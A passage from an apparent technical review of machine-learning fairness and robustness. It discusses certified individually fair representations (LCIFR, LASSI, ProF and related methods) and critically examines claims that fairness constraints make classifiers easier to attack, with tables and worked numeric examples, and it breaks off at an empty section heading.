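Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, built a system called LCIFR that provides both halves of the guarantee. They divide the work among three parties. A regulator writes the rule, a data producer trains the encoder, and a data consumer trains a classifier on the vectors. In their example, the similarity set of a person x is

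S(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every categorical field i except race, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ α for every numeric field j }

Their experiments set α to 0.3 standard deviations, which for age in a US census dataset is about four years.

The set also contains people who differ in both race and several numbers, so a certificate for it proves more than separate certificates for flips and for small changes. For example, with the linear encoder z = income + 0.2 · s, an applicant with s = 0 might be 0.4 below the approval threshold. Adding 0.3 to their income would not be enough to get them the loan, and neither would switching s to 1, which adds 0.2. Doing both adds 0.5 and gets them the loan, so this applicant would pass separate tests of stability and fairness but fail the joint one.

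The producer wants every coordinate of the vector to move by at most δ within the set:

x′ ∈ S(x) ⇒ ‖enc(x′) − enc(x)‖∞ ≤ δ

Here ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. At each training step the producer searches for a counterexample x*, a member of S(x) whose vector is as far as possible from that of x. The search is projected gradient descent, as in adversarial training. Race needs special treatment because the record stores it as a list of zeros with a single 1. Ruoss and colleagues let the search use fractions that add up to 1, so a counterexample can be half one race and half another. The fairness loss is then

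L_F = max( ‖enc(x*) − enc(x)‖∞ − δ, 0 )

It is zero if even the worst counterexample found is within δ. The producer adds it to the ordinary classification loss with a weight γ:

L = L_C + γ · L_F

Changes of race and changes of income thus enter the same search and the same penalty.

### From the encoder to a proof

The search may miss the worst counterexample, so after training the producer computes the exact maximum for each person:

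ε = max over x′ ∈ S(x) of ‖enc(x′) − enc(x)‖∞

This is possible because the encoder is a ReLU network, in which each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A variable equal to 0 or 1 can indicate which case applies, and everything else is linear. Finding the maximum is then a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that existing solvers can solve exactly. Other 0-or-1 variables represent race, so the proof covers only actual race categories, not fractional mixtures of them.

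The producer passes on the vector z = enc(x) and the number ε. Everyone similar to x has a vector inside the box that extends ε from z in each coordinate. The consumer uses the same kind of solver to check whether any point in this box gets a different label from z. If none does, the two results combine:

x′ ∈ S(x) ⇒ enc(x′) is in the box ⇒ x′ gets the same label as x

The consumer never needs to see the original record or know the rule. The consumer needs only ε from the rule to do an ordinary robustness proof. This is the best argument for treating fairness and stability as one requirement, since the proof is the same whether the box allows for changes related to fairness or to stability.

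The box usually contains points that don't correspond to any similar person, so some people who get equal treatment have no certificate. In the linear example, an applicant with s = 0 has similar people whose scores range from 0.3 below to 0.5 above the applicant's, but the box extends 0.5 in both directions. If the applicant's score is 0.4 above the threshold, every similar person gets the loan, but the proof fails because the box reaches below the threshold.

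The guarantee also depends on how the consumer trains the classifier. Ruoss and colleagues recommend training it on worst-case changes to the vectors. This made little difference for logistic regression, but for a network with two hidden layers on health data, it raised the share of people with certificates from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A consumer who skips this step may leave most people without a certificate, even with the same encoder.

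### Adding flips to small changes

Ruoss and colleagues tested several rules for who counts as similar on six datasets, always with logistic regression as the classifier. Under Noise, similar people may differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations in each numeric field. Under Cat, they may differ in certain categories and must match in everything else. Cat + Noise allows both. The method and data stay the same while the rule changes, so this is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison between enforcing one property and enforcing both. "Certified" is the share of test cases with a certificate.

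| Dataset | Free under Cat | Certified, Noise (%) | Certified, Cat (%) | Certified, both (%) | Accuracy, Noise (%) | Accuracy, Cat (%) | Accuracy, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | gender | 97.8 | 100 | 97.6 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 81.3 |
| Compas (reoffending) | race | 79.0 | 100 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
| Crime (violent crime) | state | 66.9 | 100 | 63.3 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 81.5 |
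| German (credit risk) | gender | 97.5 | 100 | 95.5 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 70.0 |
| Health (mortality) | gender, age | 97.8 | 99.8 | 97.3 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Law School (bar exam) | race, gender | 69.2 | 51.1 | 28.9 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

(The cases in Crime are communities, so there the free category is the state a community is in and not anyone's sensitive attribute.)

On five of the six datasets, the joint certified rate is within four points of the rate for Noise alone. Much of this is due to the training method. With γ = 0 (equivalent to ordinary training), the joint rate is only 24.7% on Health and 6.2% on Crime.

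The joint rule adds so little because an encoder can satisfy Cat by ignoring the free categories. If it ignores gender, changing gender has no effect on the vector, so everyone has a certificate under Cat and the joint rule is equivalent to Noise. The gap between the Noise and joint rates therefore comes largely from any use the encoder still makes of those categories. The comparison shows that adding this kind of fairness to stability lowers the rate only slightly, but not that either property helps the other. Testing that would require training an encoder on Noise and counting certificates under Cat, or the reverse, and the published results do not include this test.

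The low rates on Law School probably come from weak enforcement rather than a conflict between the two properties. Ruoss and colleagues used γ = 0.1 there, compared with 1 or 10 elsewhere, and they attribute the low rates to this choice. Even under Cat alone, only 51.1% of students received a certificate, so the encoder still relied heavily on race and gender. Leaving those two fields out of the input would have given every student a certificate under Cat and removed any difference between the joint rule and Noise.

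German has the opposite problem. Its joint certified rate is high, at 95.5%, but its accuracy of 70.0% is lower than the 71.0% from predicting "good risk" for everyone. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on good and bad risks, fell from 69.2% with ordinary training to 49.8% under the joint rule, which is no better than guessing. It was 68.3% with Cat alone and 60.8% with Noise alone, so most of the drop came with the stability requirement. On the other five datasets, balanced accuracy under the joint rule was within 1.5 points of its value with Noise alone.

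In tests on the Crime dataset, Ruoss and colleagues found that values of γ above 10 push the classifier towards predicting the majority class for everyone, which satisfies any similarity rule. They advise producers to raise γ until validation accuracy falls below the level they need. On data as unbalanced as the German dataset, balanced accuracy would be a safer guide.

The same pattern appears in a milder form when one encoder serves several tasks. Ruoss and colleagues trained an encoder on Health without the labels for five diagnosis groups, then trained classifiers to predict each group from the vectors. Certified rates ranged from 86.1% to 98.4%, which suggests that the guarantee carries over well to new tasks. But the higher a group's certified rate, the lower its balanced accuracy, which fell from 70.8% for the group with the lowest rate to 56.0% for the group with the highest. When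 a condition is rare, a classifier that seldom predicts it has few people near its decision boundary, so certificates are easy to obtain.

### Similar faces

LCIFR's rules compare fields in a record, and a photograph has no field for skin tone. The exact solvers are also too slow for large networks. Certifying one person took about 32 seconds even with only 200 hidden units in the encoder. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems with a system called LASSI.

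They define similarity with Glow, a generative model that turns an image into a vector and can turn the vector back into exactly the same image. Averaging the Glow vectors of faces labelled as pale, and subtracting the average for the other faces, gives a direction a. Moving a face's vector along a makes its skin look paler or darker. If E(x) is the Glow vector of face x, the similarity set is

S(x) = { E(x) + t · a : |t| ≤ 1 }

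This is a straight line segment in Glow's space, though the images along it would be very hard to describe pixel by pixel. A second network turns Glow vectors into the final representation. During training, LASSI randomly samples points along the segment and penalises the largest distance between their representations and that of the original face. Random sampling is good enough because the segment has only one dimension.

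LASSI's certificate uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a classifier's input many times and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, no input change below a certain size can alter the result. A related method, center smoothing, handles vector outputs. It returns the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and limits how far this centre can move within the similarity set. A face gets a certificate if this limit is smaller than the change the classifier can withstand. Both methods rely on samples, so the proof holds only with high probability.

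On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict whether someone is smiling. With ordinary training and skin tone as the sensitive attribute, only 0.6% of test faces had a certificate. Adding altered faces to the training data raised this to 12.2%, and LASSI reached 98.0%, with accuracy falling from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, youth and blond hair could all vary together, the certified rate rose from 0% to 86.5% and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. LASSI did less well on a harder task, predicting which of nine age groups someone belongs to, with certificates for 65.9% of faces and an accuracy of 41.5%. (Ordinary training gave 0% and 42.2%.)

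These results show that tools built for stability can produce fairness without much loss of accuracy. But LASSI does not certify both properties, because its similarity set contains only changes in the sensitive attributes. Even center smoothing adds its noise along the direction a. A slight blur might still change the label of a face certified against changes in skin tone.

The certificates also depend on Glow and on the choice of direction. With ordinary training, 34.0% of faces had a certificate when Peychev and colleagues computed the direction for skin tone from a linear classifier, compared with 0.6% when they computed it from averages. They warn that a person might see two faces as similar even though one lies outside the other's segment, and the guarantee does not cover such a pair.

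### A budget for differences

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, replace the yes-or-no rule with a distance that ignores chosen sensitive directions. During training, an adversary changes people's inputs to raise the model's loss, with a limit on the average distance moved. If the ignored direction is the sex field, changing someone's sex adds no distance but changing their income does, so one worst-case search again covers flips and small numeric changes. The guarantee is weaker than LCIFR's because it limits the average loss and does not protect any particular person. It also assumes that some model of the chosen type has a low loss under this attack, which means that accuracy, fairness and stability are compatible for the task. Under that assumption, the theorem shows that training will find a model with all three.

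This method compares predictions with the true labels, so a constant model, which predicts the same thing for everyone, does badly. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, object that this ties fairness to accuracy and makes it hard to adjust the balance between them. They use a separate penalty based on how much the model's output differs between similar people. The user can then choose how much weight to give fairness, but a constant model counts as perfectly fair.

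### Certificates for everyone

LCIFR certifies one person at a time, and a new applicant may not receive a certificate. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, seek a guarantee for every possible input, but only for changes in the sensitive attribute. They note that Fairify, an earlier verification tool, found violations in 19 of 25 commonly used classifiers and was inconclusive on the other six. Their method starts with a network that provably treats everyone alike, then trains it while randomly replacing the sensitive attribute. In tests on six datasets, flipping that attribute changed no predictions, and accuracy averaged about 0.7 points lower than with ordinary training.

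The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses a linear approximation and shows only that each training update is expected to preserve fairness. A classifier that never receives the sensitive attribute is certain to preserve fairness in this sense, and Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with this simpler option. Their comparison with LCIFR may also understate its fairness. They report that under LCIFR 51.1% of Law School students kept the same prediction after a flip, and conclude that the remaining 2,191 were treated unfairly. Both this figure and their 25.6% for ordinary training match the certified rates in the table above. If these are certified rates, some of those students may have been treated equally without a proof of it.

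Extending such a guarantee to small numeric changes would make the classifier nearly useless. Suppose a bank lends only to people above an income cutoff. Two applicants just above and just below the cutoff are similar under the rule but get different decisions. To certify every possible applicant, the bank would have to make the same decision for neighbouring incomes, and therefore for all incomes. Its decisions could depend only on the categories that the rule holds fixed. This is why Cat can reach 100% everywhere, while Noise and the joint rule can reach it only if no one in the test data is close to the boundary. Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by working with probabilities, since the chance of a loan can rise gradually with income.

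Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repair an existing network and certify it for a chosen list of 100 people rather than for everyone. Their system, ProF, computes limits on the internal features of everyone similar to a listed person and trains the network to tighten those limits. It then finds the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in each similarity set the same label. Some of their rules combine a change in the sensitive attribute with a small numeric change. Before repair, an average of 4.67% of the listed people had someone in their similarity set with a different prediction, and after repair none did. In the full datasets, which the proof does not cover, the share fell from 6.68% to 0.52%. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.90 points for the joint rules and rules that let two sensitive attributes vary, compared with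 2.27 points for rules that change a single attribute.

ProF's joint rules are much less demanding than LCIFR's. On census data, for example, similar people may differ by one hour in weekly working time but must match in every other non-sensitive field. In the original network, allowing this difference as well as a change of gender raised the share of people with an unequal counterpart only from 2.74% to 3.26%. The results confirm that a network can satisfy both requirements for a given list of people, but the stability requirement is slight.

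Ma and colleagues also tried training on flipped records alone, which bears on whether fairness training carries over to stability. They report that it worked much less well under the joint rules, but their average for flips includes three experiments on Compas that have no joint version. In the six experiments that appear in both sets, flip training reduced the unequal cases in the full datasets by about 37% under the flip rules and 32% under the joint ones. The difference is small, but one would not expect such small numeric changes to produce a large difference.

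Checking an existing network remains difficult. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which searches for pairs of people who differ only in protected attributes and get different labels. It can prove that no such pair exists if it explores every path through the network, but large models have too many paths to explore. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises verifiers such as Fairify for returning a counterexample without distinguishing serious violations from minor ones, so a developer cannot tell which to fix first.

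### Outside the similarity set

A certificate covers only the differences the rule allows, which usually do not include differences in proxies. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes comparing only people with identical non-sensitive attributes as too permissive, because a field such as postcode can reveal ethnicity. An encoder that ignores race but relies on postcode would give every applicant a certificate under Cat. Allowing small numeric changes as well does not help, because people with different postcodes still do not count as similar.

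A regulator can write a broader rule. In one experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, two law students of different races count as similar if their grades give them nearly the same rank within their own racial groups, even if the grades are far apart. LCIFR raised the certified rate under this rule from 56.5% to 76.9% with no loss of accuracy. But someone has to decide that rank within the group is the right comparison, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful regulator may build a bias into the rule.

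A certificate for individuals also does not limit the differences between groups. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) certifies the demographic parity gap instead. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. Estimating the share of each group in every cell gives an upper limit on the gap that holds, with high probability, for any classifier a vendor trains on these vectors. Unlike LCIFR, FARE does not need the vendor's cooperation. But it does not guarantee stability, because the tree splits people at sharp thresholds, and a tiny change in income can move someone near a threshold into a different cell.

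Finally, a model can satisfy every similarity rule by treating everyone the same, even if its predictions are poor. Ruoss and colleagues point out that on Law School, if an encoder mapped all students to the same point and a classifier always predicted the more common outcome, the model would be right 73.7% of the time. Every student would have a certificate, whereas a model that was right 84.5% of the time had certificates for 28.9% of students under the joint rule.

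## The case that fairness constraints weaken robustness

Flip invariance and individual fairness resemble stability because they limit how much a decision may change when someone's record changes. Accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups, sets no such limit. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that enforcing accuracy parity makes a model easier to attack.

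The argument is that if one group's data form a tight cluster and another's are scattered, a model trained only for accuracy will make more mistakes about the scattered group. A fairness constraint that equalises the error rates moves the decision boundary towards the tight cluster. Because that cluster is dense, more people end up close enough to the boundary for a small perturbation to change their prediction.

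### Natural error, boundary error and distance

Tran and colleagues split robust error into two parts, with ε again as the limit on the size of a perturbation τ:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

natural error = P( f(X) ≠ Y )

boundary error = P( f(X) = Y, and f(X + τ) ≠ f(X) for some ‖τ‖ ≤ ε )

Natural error is the ordinary error rate. Boundary error is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify after some perturbation of size ε or less. A person's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes their prediction, so boundary error counts the correctly classified people within ε of the boundary.

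A constraint that makes a model less accurate also raises its robust error, even if none of its decisions has become more sensitive, so only a rise in boundary error is evidence that the constraint has reduced stability.

### Three thresholds for two groups

The theory describes each person by a single number X, which is normally distributed in two groups of equal size. In the first group X has mean μ₋ and standard deviation 1, and in the second it has a higher mean μ₊ and a larger standard deviation K. The model predicts which group a person belongs to, so the sensitive attribute is also the label. It predicts the second group whenever X is above a threshold θ, which must be between the two means.

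Tran and colleagues compare three thresholds. With Δ for the distance between the means, they are

fair: θ_f = μ₋ + Δ/(K + 1)

natural: θ* = μ₋ − Δ/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √( 2(K² − 1) ln K + Δ² )

robust: θ_r = μ₋ − (Δ − (K² + 1)ε)/(K² − 1) + K/(K² − 1) · √( 2(K² − 1) ln K + (Δ − 2ε)² )

The fair threshold gives both groups the same error rate, so it lies the same number of standard deviations from each mean. The natural threshold minimises natural error and lies where the two density curves cross. The robust threshold minimises robust error. An attacker can move everyone in the first group up by ε and everyone in the second group down by ε, so the robust threshold is the natural threshold for two groups whose means are 2ε closer together.

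The main theorem puts the three in order:

θ_f ≤ θ* ≤ θ_r

It holds when ε ≤ Δ/2 and 1 < K ≤ min(exp((Δ − 2ε)²/2), Δ/ε − 1). The fair threshold therefore has the highest robust error of the three, and the robust threshold has the lowest. The same is true of boundary error under slightly stricter conditions.

A further theorem is that, among all thresholds between the two means, the fair one has the smallest average distance to the people on either side. Shifting a threshold slightly to the right moves it closer to everyone on its right and further from everyone on its left, so the average distance is smallest when half of all people are on each side. Because the groups are equally large, equal error rates mean that as many people from the first group are wrongly above the threshold as people from the second group are wrongly below it, which leaves half of all people on each side. The result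 depends on the groups being the same size and on the group being the label.

### A worked case

This example uses means of −1 and 1, K = 5 and ε = 0.1. The theorem's limit on K is then 5.05, so K = 5 is just under it. Tran and colleagues also illustrate the theory with K = 10, which is over the limit. The table adds a partly fair threshold, which minimises natural error plus λ times half the difference between the groups' error rates, with λ = 0.5. According to another of their theorems, any λ above (K − 1)/(K + 1), here 0.67, gives the fully fair threshold.

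| Threshold | θ | Error, tight group (%) | Error, scattered group (%) | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.67 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 2.3 | 39.2 | 2.53 |
| Partly fair | 0.03 | 15.2 | 42.3 | 28.7 | 1.6 | 30.4 | 2.63 |
| Natural | 0.79 | 3.6 | 48.4 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 26.8 | 2.91 |
| Robust | 0.89 | 2.9 | 49.2 | 26.0 | 0.8 | 26.8 | 2.95 |

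Moving from the natural threshold to the fair one raises robust error by 12.4 points. About 10.9 of these points come from lost accuracy and only 1.5 from added sensitivity, so using robust error alone exaggerates how much fairness reduces stability.

Still, the share of correctly classified people whom an attacker could flip more than triples, from 1.1% to 3.6%. The added sensitivity also depends on the size of the attack. With ε = 0.5, which is outside the theorem's range, boundary error would rise by 6.7 points instead of 1.5. Sensitivity can also increase before the model loses much accuracy. The partly fair threshold nearly doubles boundary error while raising natural error by only 2.7 points, though it leaves a 27-point gap between the groups' error rates.

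Nearly all the new vulnerability is in the tight group, which started with the lower error rate. Its boundary error rises from 0.9% to 3.8%, while the scattered group's stays at about 0.8%.

Tran and colleagues conclude that fairness and robustness cannot be achieved together in this task, because they require moving the threshold in opposite directions. The theorem shows that no single threshold is best for both when K is greater than 1. But in this example, moving from the natural threshold to the robust one lowers robust error by only 0.04 points, so almost all of the conflict is between accuracy parity and ordinary accuracy.

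### Experiments on images

To see whether the same thing happens in deep networks, Tran and colleagues trained image classifiers on three datasets. UTKFace contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces, and the classifiers predicted either ethnicity (five categories) or age (nine bands). Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They used a simple six-layer convolutional network and two larger standard designs, ResNet-50 and VGG-13.

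They enforced fairness with a penalty on differences in average loss:

training loss = overall loss + λ · Σ | loss for group a − overall loss |

The sum runs over all groups, and λ ranged from 0 to 2. The main attack was RFGSM, which starts with a random step and then follows the gradient to raise the loss. The experiments also used projected gradient descent.

As λ rose, the differences in error between groups shrank, natural error generally rose, and the average distance to the boundary fell sharply. On the UTKFace ethnicity task, the fair versions of VGG-13 had boundary errors up to 9% larger than those of the ordinary version, though the wording is unclear about whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. Tran and colleagues report the same trend for other networks and datasets, and for a different method of enforcing fairness that gives extra weight to the groups with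 the highest losses. With a small amount of extra weight, however, natural error on the age task fell.

The boundary errors are better evidence than the distances. A less accurate network has fewer correct predictions for an attacker to overturn, so lost accuracy alone would tend to lower boundary error. But boundary error rose, so an attacker could overturn a larger share of the remaining correct predictions than before.

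The distances are harder to interpret because Tran and colleagues could not compute them exactly for deep networks. They instead used the difference between the two highest class probabilities, which measures confidence. If a network gives two classes scores of 2 and 0, the standard conversion to probabilities gives 0.88 and 0.12, a difference of 0.76. Halving every score reduces the difference to 0.46 without changing any decision or any true distance to the boundary. A fairness penalty that made a network less confident would therefore seem to bring people closer to the boundary even if the boundary had not moved.

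The experiments also do not compare the fairness-constrained networks with networks that are equally inaccurate for another reason, such as shorter training, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy parity itself makes predictions fragile or whether any constraint that interferes with learning would.

### Training for both goals

Tran and colleagues also trained networks on UTKFace ethnicity for fairness and robustness together. They combined adversarial training on perturbations up to size ε* with the fairness penalty computed on unperturbed images. Increasing ε* raised the average distance to the boundary but also considerably increased natural error. Increasing λ lowered the distance.

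They present this as further evidence that fairness, robustness and accuracy are hard to achieve together. But adversarial training improved robustness at every value of λ they tried, so the fairness penalty did not stop it from working. The results are consistent with a network that is fairer and more robust than an ordinary one, but less accurate. In a more recent experiment, Rivas and Frank instead applied their limit on the demographic parity gap to the perturbed records.

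The remedy that Tran and colleagues propose is to change the loss function. For a binary label Y coded as −1 or 1 and a classifier score f(X), the product Y · f(X) is negative when the prediction is wrong. The ramp loss is

ramp loss = min( 1, max( 0, 1 − Y · f(X) ) )

The ramp loss counts each mistake the same and never exceeds 1, however wrong the score is. The usual log-loss has no upper limit. It is about 1.3 when Y · f(X) = −1 and about 10 when Y · f(X) = −10. A scattered group has more people far on the wrong side of the boundary, and under log-loss a few of them can dominate the group's average loss. A penalty that equalises average losses may then move the boundary further into the tight group than equal error rates would require.

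In the two-group model, the ramp loss gave a lower robust error than the log-loss and the exponential loss. Tran and colleagues report that VGG-13 and ResNet-50 networks trained with the ramp loss were both fairer and more robust than those trained with the standard loss in the vast majority of cases, under both kinds of attack. This suggests that the method of enforcing fairness caused part of the damage to robustness in the main experiments.

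The theorem still applies to the ramp loss, though. The fair threshold in the worked case already weights every mistake equally, and its boundary error is still almost three times the natural threshold's. The ramp loss is also flat wherever the prediction is wrong, so a misclassified person has no direct influence on the next training step. That could slow learning about the group the model serves worst.

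### When the group is not the label

In all of these experiments, as in the theory, the groups are the classes that the network predicts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy parity means that the network recognises ships as reliably as frogs. On UTKFace, it means that a network that predicts ethnicity is equally accurate for each ethnicity. A bank that predicts repayment and wants equal error rates for men and women has a different problem. Each group contains both people who repay and people who don't, and equalising the error rates can move the threshold in either direction.

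A fairness constraint can even move the decision threshold away from the applicants clustered near it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, half of each group would repay, and the bank approves everyone who scores above a threshold. Four men who would default score 1.9, and ten men and ten women who would repay score 2.1. All the other repayers and four women who would default score 6. The remaining defaulters score −4.

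The most accurate threshold is 2, which misclassifies only the four women with high scores. To equalise the error rates, the bank must also misclassify four men. It can do this by lowering the threshold to −1, which approves the four men who would default. Natural error rises from 2% to 4%. But robust error for perturbations of up to 0.2 falls from 14% to 4%, because 24 correctly classified people were within 0.2 of the old threshold and nobody is within 0.2 of the new one.

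The example is contrived, but it shows that accuracy parity does not generally bring the boundary closer to people. Whether it does so on real data with separate groups and labels has to be tested, and some evidence predates Tran and colleagues' work.

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) trained four types of model on each of eight tabular datasets, including US mortgage applications and German credit records. They trained each type with and without reweighing, which gives every combination of group and outcome its own weight during training. They measured robustness by the average size of the smallest change an attack needed to alter a prediction, an estimate of the distance from an input to the decision boundary.

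Reweighing substantially reduced bias in all cases. Robustness tended to fall, sometimes markedly, but rose in a few cases. The fairness measure was the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions, which is closer to demographic parity than to accuracy parity. The pattern therefore appears with a different fairness criterion and with labels that are separate from the groups. But each run attacked only 20 records, so the individual estimates are rough, and the study does not examine whether robustness fell because a boundary moved into a tight cluster.

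Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, tested twelve fairness methods on a small neural network. For each pair of a fairness measure and an attack, they counted how many methods caused a trade-off between fairness and robustness. The highest count in their published results for German credit is five of the twelve, which doesn't support their description of the trade-off as "inevitable". For the demographic parity gap and projected gradient descent, the count is four when the sensitive attribute is sex and three when it is age.

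Three of the twelve methods only adjust the outputs of a finished model. Ji and colleagues note that such methods usually rule out this kind of attack, so these counts may really be out of nine. They also define a trade-off as any case in which one measure improves and the other gets worse, so a method that failed to improve fairness but made the network more robust would count too. The results suggest that fairness methods sometimes weaken robustness but often do not.

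*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) studies a different kind of robustness, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of changing an applicant's record. On Compas, models under a strict fairness limit lost more accuracy to such attacks than models under a looser one. The attacks on fair models did the most damage to the majority group, white defendants. This fits the idea that fairness constraints help an attacker harm the group that the model would otherwise favour. However, a model can resist corrupted training data and still be sensitive to small changes in its inputs.

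### How later work uses the result

Several surveys have since adopted the conclusion without testing it themselves. *SoK* (2023), which catalogues how defences against one risk affect others, lists fair models as easier to fool because their training data are closer to the boundary. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, classify adversarial training and group fairness as conflicting, on the grounds that the first pushes the boundary away from the data and the second brings it closer. Both surveys rely on Tran and colleagues for this. However, Duddu and colleagues also cite several systems that combine the two goals by giving more weight to minority groups during adversarial training.

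Cresswell also cites the result and adds a separate reason to expect a conflict. Fairness methods often increase the influence of under-represented groups on training, which can make those groups easier to attack. In the two-group model, the newly vulnerable people belong to the group that previously had the lower error rate, whereas under Cresswell's explanation they belong to the group the fairness method was meant to help. Reporting boundary errors separately for each group would help distinguish the two explanations.

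Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) describe *Amulet*, a software library for running such tests. They list distance to the decision boundary among the factors that may explain side effects between defences, and say that no one has yet evaluated these factors comprehensively. The library includes a fairness method and a standard attack, but their new experiments examine other combinations.

### From a classifier to an encoder

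In the two-group model, the fair, natural and robust classifiers all use the same number X and differ only in their thresholds. An encoder that passed on X unchanged would serve all three equally well. The theorem therefore describes a conflict in how classifiers use a representation, and does not rule out a representation that is both fair and stable.

The conflict also depends on defining fairness as accuracy parity. Tran and colleagues assume that the model does not receive the sensitive attribute, so flipping a recorded attribute cannot change any prediction. Even the most robust threshold is therefore flip invariant, and the theorem doesn't count against the kind of fairness that NIFTY enforces. Requiring group independence would make the task impossible, because a vector that contained no information about the group would contain none about the label either.

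The distance to the boundary is the part of the explanation that could carry over. For an encoder followed by a threshold, this distance is at least the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Making an encoder invariant can reduce this ratio by removing useful information. Suppose repayers and defaulters differ on average by 2 standard deviations in income and 2 in credit history. An encoder that adds the two with weights of 0.71 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and puts the averages 2.83 apart, so the average repayer is 1.41 from a threshold halfway between them. If the encoder has to ignore credit history because it reveals the sensitive attribute, it can use only income. With a weight of 1 on income, its Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the averages are only 2 apart and the distance falls to 1. A larger weight would not help, because it would increase the margin and the Lipschitz constant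 by the same factor.

Removing the attribute itself can raise or lower robustness. Under the encoder z = 10 · income + 5 · s from the first section, with a threshold of 20, an applicant with an income of 2.5 has a ratio of 0.45 if s = 0 and 0.89 if s = 1. Setting the weight on s to zero gives both applicants a ratio of 0.5. The applicant with s = 0 becomes slightly harder to attack and the applicant with s = 1 becomes much easier to attack, even though the encoder has become smoother.

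Tran and colleagues did not test either effect. Their penalty acts on the errors of a complete network. It presumably changes the inner layers too, but they do not train an encoder to hide an attribute and then attack the classifiers that use its vectors. The closest comparison so far is FairGCN, the graph network trained against an adversary. Its stability results were mixed, and the test used random noise, not a worst-case attack.

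## What training for robustness does to group gaps

Robustness training could also change how a model treats different groups. RobustGCN, the attack-resistant graph network, was less sensitive to flips than plain GCN, but a flip test does not measure error or approval rates by group. Most early studies of adversarial training measured gaps between output classes, such as cats and ships, and these results do not carry over directly to protected groups such as men and women.

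### Gaps between classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the two classes with the highest error under ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

| Class | Natural error, ordinary training (%) | Natural error, adversarial training (%) | Robust error, ordinary training (%) | Robust error, adversarial training (%) |
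|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |

With adversarial training, the gap in natural error between cats and cars tripled, from 9.5 percentage points to 28.7. The dataset has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the increase. The ratio of cat error to car error fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7, though the ratio of cat error to ship error rose from 3.2 to 5.4. All classes started with the same robust error, because an attacker could fool the ordinary model on every image, but adversarial training then helped some classes much more than others.

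Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also compared classes in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. They warned that a good average can give a false sense of security because an attacker can target the weakest class.

Training against larger perturbations can lower accuracy on the weakest classes, even under attack. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, varied the size of the training perturbations from 4 to 16 and tested every model against perturbations of 16. For a ResNet-50 network under a single-step attack, average accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. Accuracy on ships rose from 34.2% to 62.4%, but accuracy on cats fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. The standard deviation of accuracy across classes grew from about 11 points to 20.

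The spread also grew under stronger attacks, but those results are less informative. Under a 20-step attack, the network trained with the smallest perturbations got only 3.3% of images right on average. Accuracy could hardly differ between classes because it was close to zero for almost all of them. Training with larger perturbations raised the average to 23.9%, which left more room for a gap.

### From classes to people

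When the classes are not the groups, as with a bank that separates repayers from defaulters, a gap between classes can affect each group measure differently. Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women would repay, and the bank's model misclassifies 10% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, whatever their sex. Adversarial training then changes these error rates to 5% for repayers and 30% for defaulters. The error rate for men stays at 10%, because the changes cancel out, but for women it rises to 15%. In general, if the error rates within each class are the same for both sexes,

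accuracy gap = |difference in repayment rates| × |difference in class error rates|

which here is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Accuracy parity has therefore got worse. But the demographic parity gap has shrunk from 16 points to 13, because the bank now approves 82% of men and 69% of women instead of 74% and 58%. The equal opportunity gap is zero throughout. Results about cats and ships are thus a reason to check for accuracy gaps between groups with different base rates, but they do not predict what will happen to the other group measures.

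### Unequal difficulty and unequal spread

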